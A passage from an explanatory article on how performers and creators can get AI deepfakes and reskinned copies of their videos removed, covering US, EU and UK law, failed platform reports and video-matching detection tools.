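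The Act gives an uploader few ways to fight a false report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the Act, unlike the copyright procedure, has no counter-notice, no process for restoring a video, and no penalty for knowingly sending a false request. Senders also do not have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury. Miers wonders whether a description as vague as "nudes of me from college" would oblige a platform to act. The platform has two days to decide, often with no reliable way to check who is asking, and the safest decision is usually to remove the video.

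A jealous former partner or an anti-porn campaigner could therefore claim to be the woman in a performer's video and get it taken down. The performer would lose sales while she tried to find out what had happened. Jennifer complains more generally that legislators who write laws on porn end up "taking away your income again" when they could give performers more rights in their own images.

But the same loose procedure also helps source persons. If platforms had to establish whose body a video shows before removing it, Jennifer might wait months. Most of the safeguards critics want would not slow removals, though. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to publish how many videos they take down under the Act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sought changes to protect lawful speech while Congress was considering the bill. Congress passed it without those changes,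 and EFF now plans to watch for excessive removals. Another commentary, in Tech Policy Press, urges platforms to design their procedures so that consensual material stays up.

Platforms could also create their own counter-notice process, since nothing in the Act stops them from telling the uploader about a removal and asking for evidence of consent. In many disputes that evidence would distinguish the two situations quite well, because a performer selling her own scene can produce a signed release from everyone in it, while the person who posted the deepfake could not produce one from Jennifer. But a company that restored a video by mistake might face an FTC penalty, and it risks little by leaving a lawful video down, so it may not think the work is worthwhile.

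### Can she sue the platform?

The removal rules give victims no right to sue a platform that fails to comply. Most claims under other laws face an obstacle in Section 230, a provision of a 1996 US law that generally prevents courts from holding platforms liable for what their users post. Someone like Jennifer could sue the uploader for emotional distress, but probably not the site.

Section 230 does not block claims under intellectual property law, so a copyright owner can sue a platform that fails to act on a valid notice. Courts have disagreed about whether a state publicity claim counts as intellectual property. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal intellectual property law, which leaves out state publicity claims. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, took the opposite view. It let Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia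 news presenter, continue her publicity claim against Facebook after a shop's security camera photo of her appeared in an online dating advertisement.

Paige Davis would want a court to follow *Hepp*. But large platforms' terms of service often require disputes to be heard in California, where *CCBill* applies. Hepp was also plainly recognisable in the advertisement. Even if Davis won the argument about Section 230, she would still have to prove her publicity claim.

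### Notices in Europe and the UK

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of content that breaks EU law or a member country's law. The sender must say where the content is and explain why it is illegal. The platform must decide promptly and carefully and tell the sender how to challenge the decision. Larger platforms must also handle complaints about their decisions and cannot leave those complaints entirely to software.

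This could apply to all three cases, but the person sending the notice has to identify another law that the video breaks. A notice makes a platform aware of illegal content, and so potentially liable for it, only if a careful company could recognise that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A copyright notice with two nearly identical videos ought to meet that standard. Kjetil Krogstad would find it much harder to convince a moderator that a rabbit is personal data about him. If Denmark passes its bill on digital imitations, he could at least cite a rule about copied performances.

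The *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025 may help with sexual material. A false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace had offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread to other sites. The Court of Justice held that the operator was responsible for her data under the GDPR. Before publishing advertisements with sensitive data, the operator should have checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had her explicit consent. It could not rely on the protection EU law usually gives hosts.

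A person's sex life is sensitive data too, so Jennifer could argue that a porn site covered by the GDPR should have checked that she had consented before publishing the deepfake. She would first have to show that the finished video is still data about her. It is also unclear how far the judgment applies beyond marketplaces. The Romanian operator had reserved broad rights to use the advertisements for its own purposes, and a court might treat an ordinary video platform differently.

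In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it. Sharing intimate images without consent is one of the Act's priority offences, so platforms must also try to stop users from seeing these images. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

A British platform must treat a video as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that somebody committed an offence. This standard is much easier for a source person to meet than the one in a criminal trial. The English sharing offence does not mention identifiability, and her original file is good evidence of whose body the video shows. This Act does little for Davis and Krogstad because it concerns crimes and excludes copyright offences.

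### Why thousands of reports failed

Davis told Tom's Guide that the thousands of followers who reported the copy of her car video were all told within 48 hours that "this AI girl does not go against community standards." Days later the platform removed the clip, then restored it after another two days. The intellectual property form that finally worked took 20 minutes and required government-issued identification, timestamps from the video and formal legal language.

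The number of complaints probably made no difference. In response to them, the platform considered whether the AI woman had broken its rules, and a video of an invented woman chatting in a car breaks few rules. The form concerned who owned the footage, and Davis could prove that she did. A creator with far fewer followers could have used the same form if she knew about it and owned her video.

Meta also rejected comedian Julia Jasunas's impersonation report about the account "Aylen Skye". According to Bot Mutiny, fellow comedian George Brett Olson says Meta told his followers that the copy of his routine broke no rules. All the AI accounts that *WIRED* had flagged were still on Instagram in mid-October 2026. By then most of Skye's posts carried an AI label, but the account itself did not.

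A rule against impersonation should catch scammers who pose as Sophie Lloyd, but "Mila Vasari" has a different name and face. The more of Lloyd an editor removes from her own video, the less the result looks like impersonation. Moderators need a separate rule for copied performances.

Platforms may fail to act even when the person in a fake is recognisable. On 17 September 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, ordered the company to remove two AI-generated videos from Facebook. One showed a Scottish councillor appearing to make inflammatory remarks about refugees. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026) reports that the councillor had complained, but Meta's systems did not prioritise the video for human review and it stayed up. The board called the company's safeguards against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally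 inadequate". The councillor's complaint failed even though her face was in the video, so Davis's difficulties cannot be entirely due to the absence of hers.

### Can software find a person who is no longer there?

Likeness detection tools typically work by matching faces. YouTube's tool, which it began offering to creators in October 2025, asked them for identification and a short video of themselves, then looked for their faces in other people's uploads. This suits people whose faces appear in a fake, but it would be of little use to Davis and none to Krogstad. Facial recognition found Jennifer only because the swap had left parts of her own face in place. Such a tool has nothing to match if an editor redraws the whole head.

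Software that compares *videos*, such as the alert tool that Instagram introduced in November, is more promising. Technopolis News' *Instagram extends its anti-repost tool to AI-altered videos* (2026) explains that a creator who receives an alert can choose between four responses:

- block the copy on Instagram and Facebook
- add an "original by" label with a link to the source video
- leave the copy up and track how well it does
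- give up the claim.

The label could help Lloyd get credit for her work, because a popular copy would then send viewers to her page. It would be a terrible remedy for Jennifer, who does not want anyone to trace a deepfake back to her.

Meta is also extending the tool to AI-generated videos that replace the pictures in a creator's video but keep the original audio. It planned to start with a small group of creators in the following weeks. Case B involves almost exactly this kind of video, so the software should be able to find Davis's copy whatever face appears on screen. The "Mila Vasari" clips also kept the original sound, so they should be just as easy to detect.

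Audio matching will miss copies in which an AI voice repeats the words. According to 新京报, Instagram responded to the BBC's investigation by saying it was developing ways to recognise less obvious copies, such as videos that keep the original lines or joke and use AI to replace only the pictures. Meta added that it was exploring ways to limit the reach of accounts that repeatedly break the rules. The A.V. Club cautions that the company cannot guarantee that the tool will work.

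Reba Rocket of Takedown Piracy told MIT Technology Review that Twitter and Facebook have the same technology as her company and could identify an infringement instantly, "but they choose not to." Her company's digital fingerprints show that matching altered footage on a large scale is possible, but acting on every match may not be safe, because some copies are licensed and others may be parody or fair use. Alerting the creator and letting them decide seems a reasonable compromise, provided that the uploader can object.

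Even a perfect tool would not stop people from trying again. Alwyn Cruz, who exposes fake AI musicians online, says in Βλαχάκης that for every account a platform closes, another opens, and that creators usually never learn who is behind it. Limiting the reach of repeat offenders would do little if a platform could not recognize them when they opened new accounts.

Case C is the hardest to detect. Many dance videos use popular songs, so matching music would flag thousands of unrelated clips. If the rabbit's maker had also changed the room, there would be no matching picture either. A platform could extract the motion from both videos as stick figures, much as reskinning tools do, and compare them. Meta has not said it plans to do this. Such a tool would also flag fans who had learned Krogstad's steps and filmed themselves, so somebody would still have to watch the videos and decide whether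 the rabbit's maker had copied his recording or only his dance.
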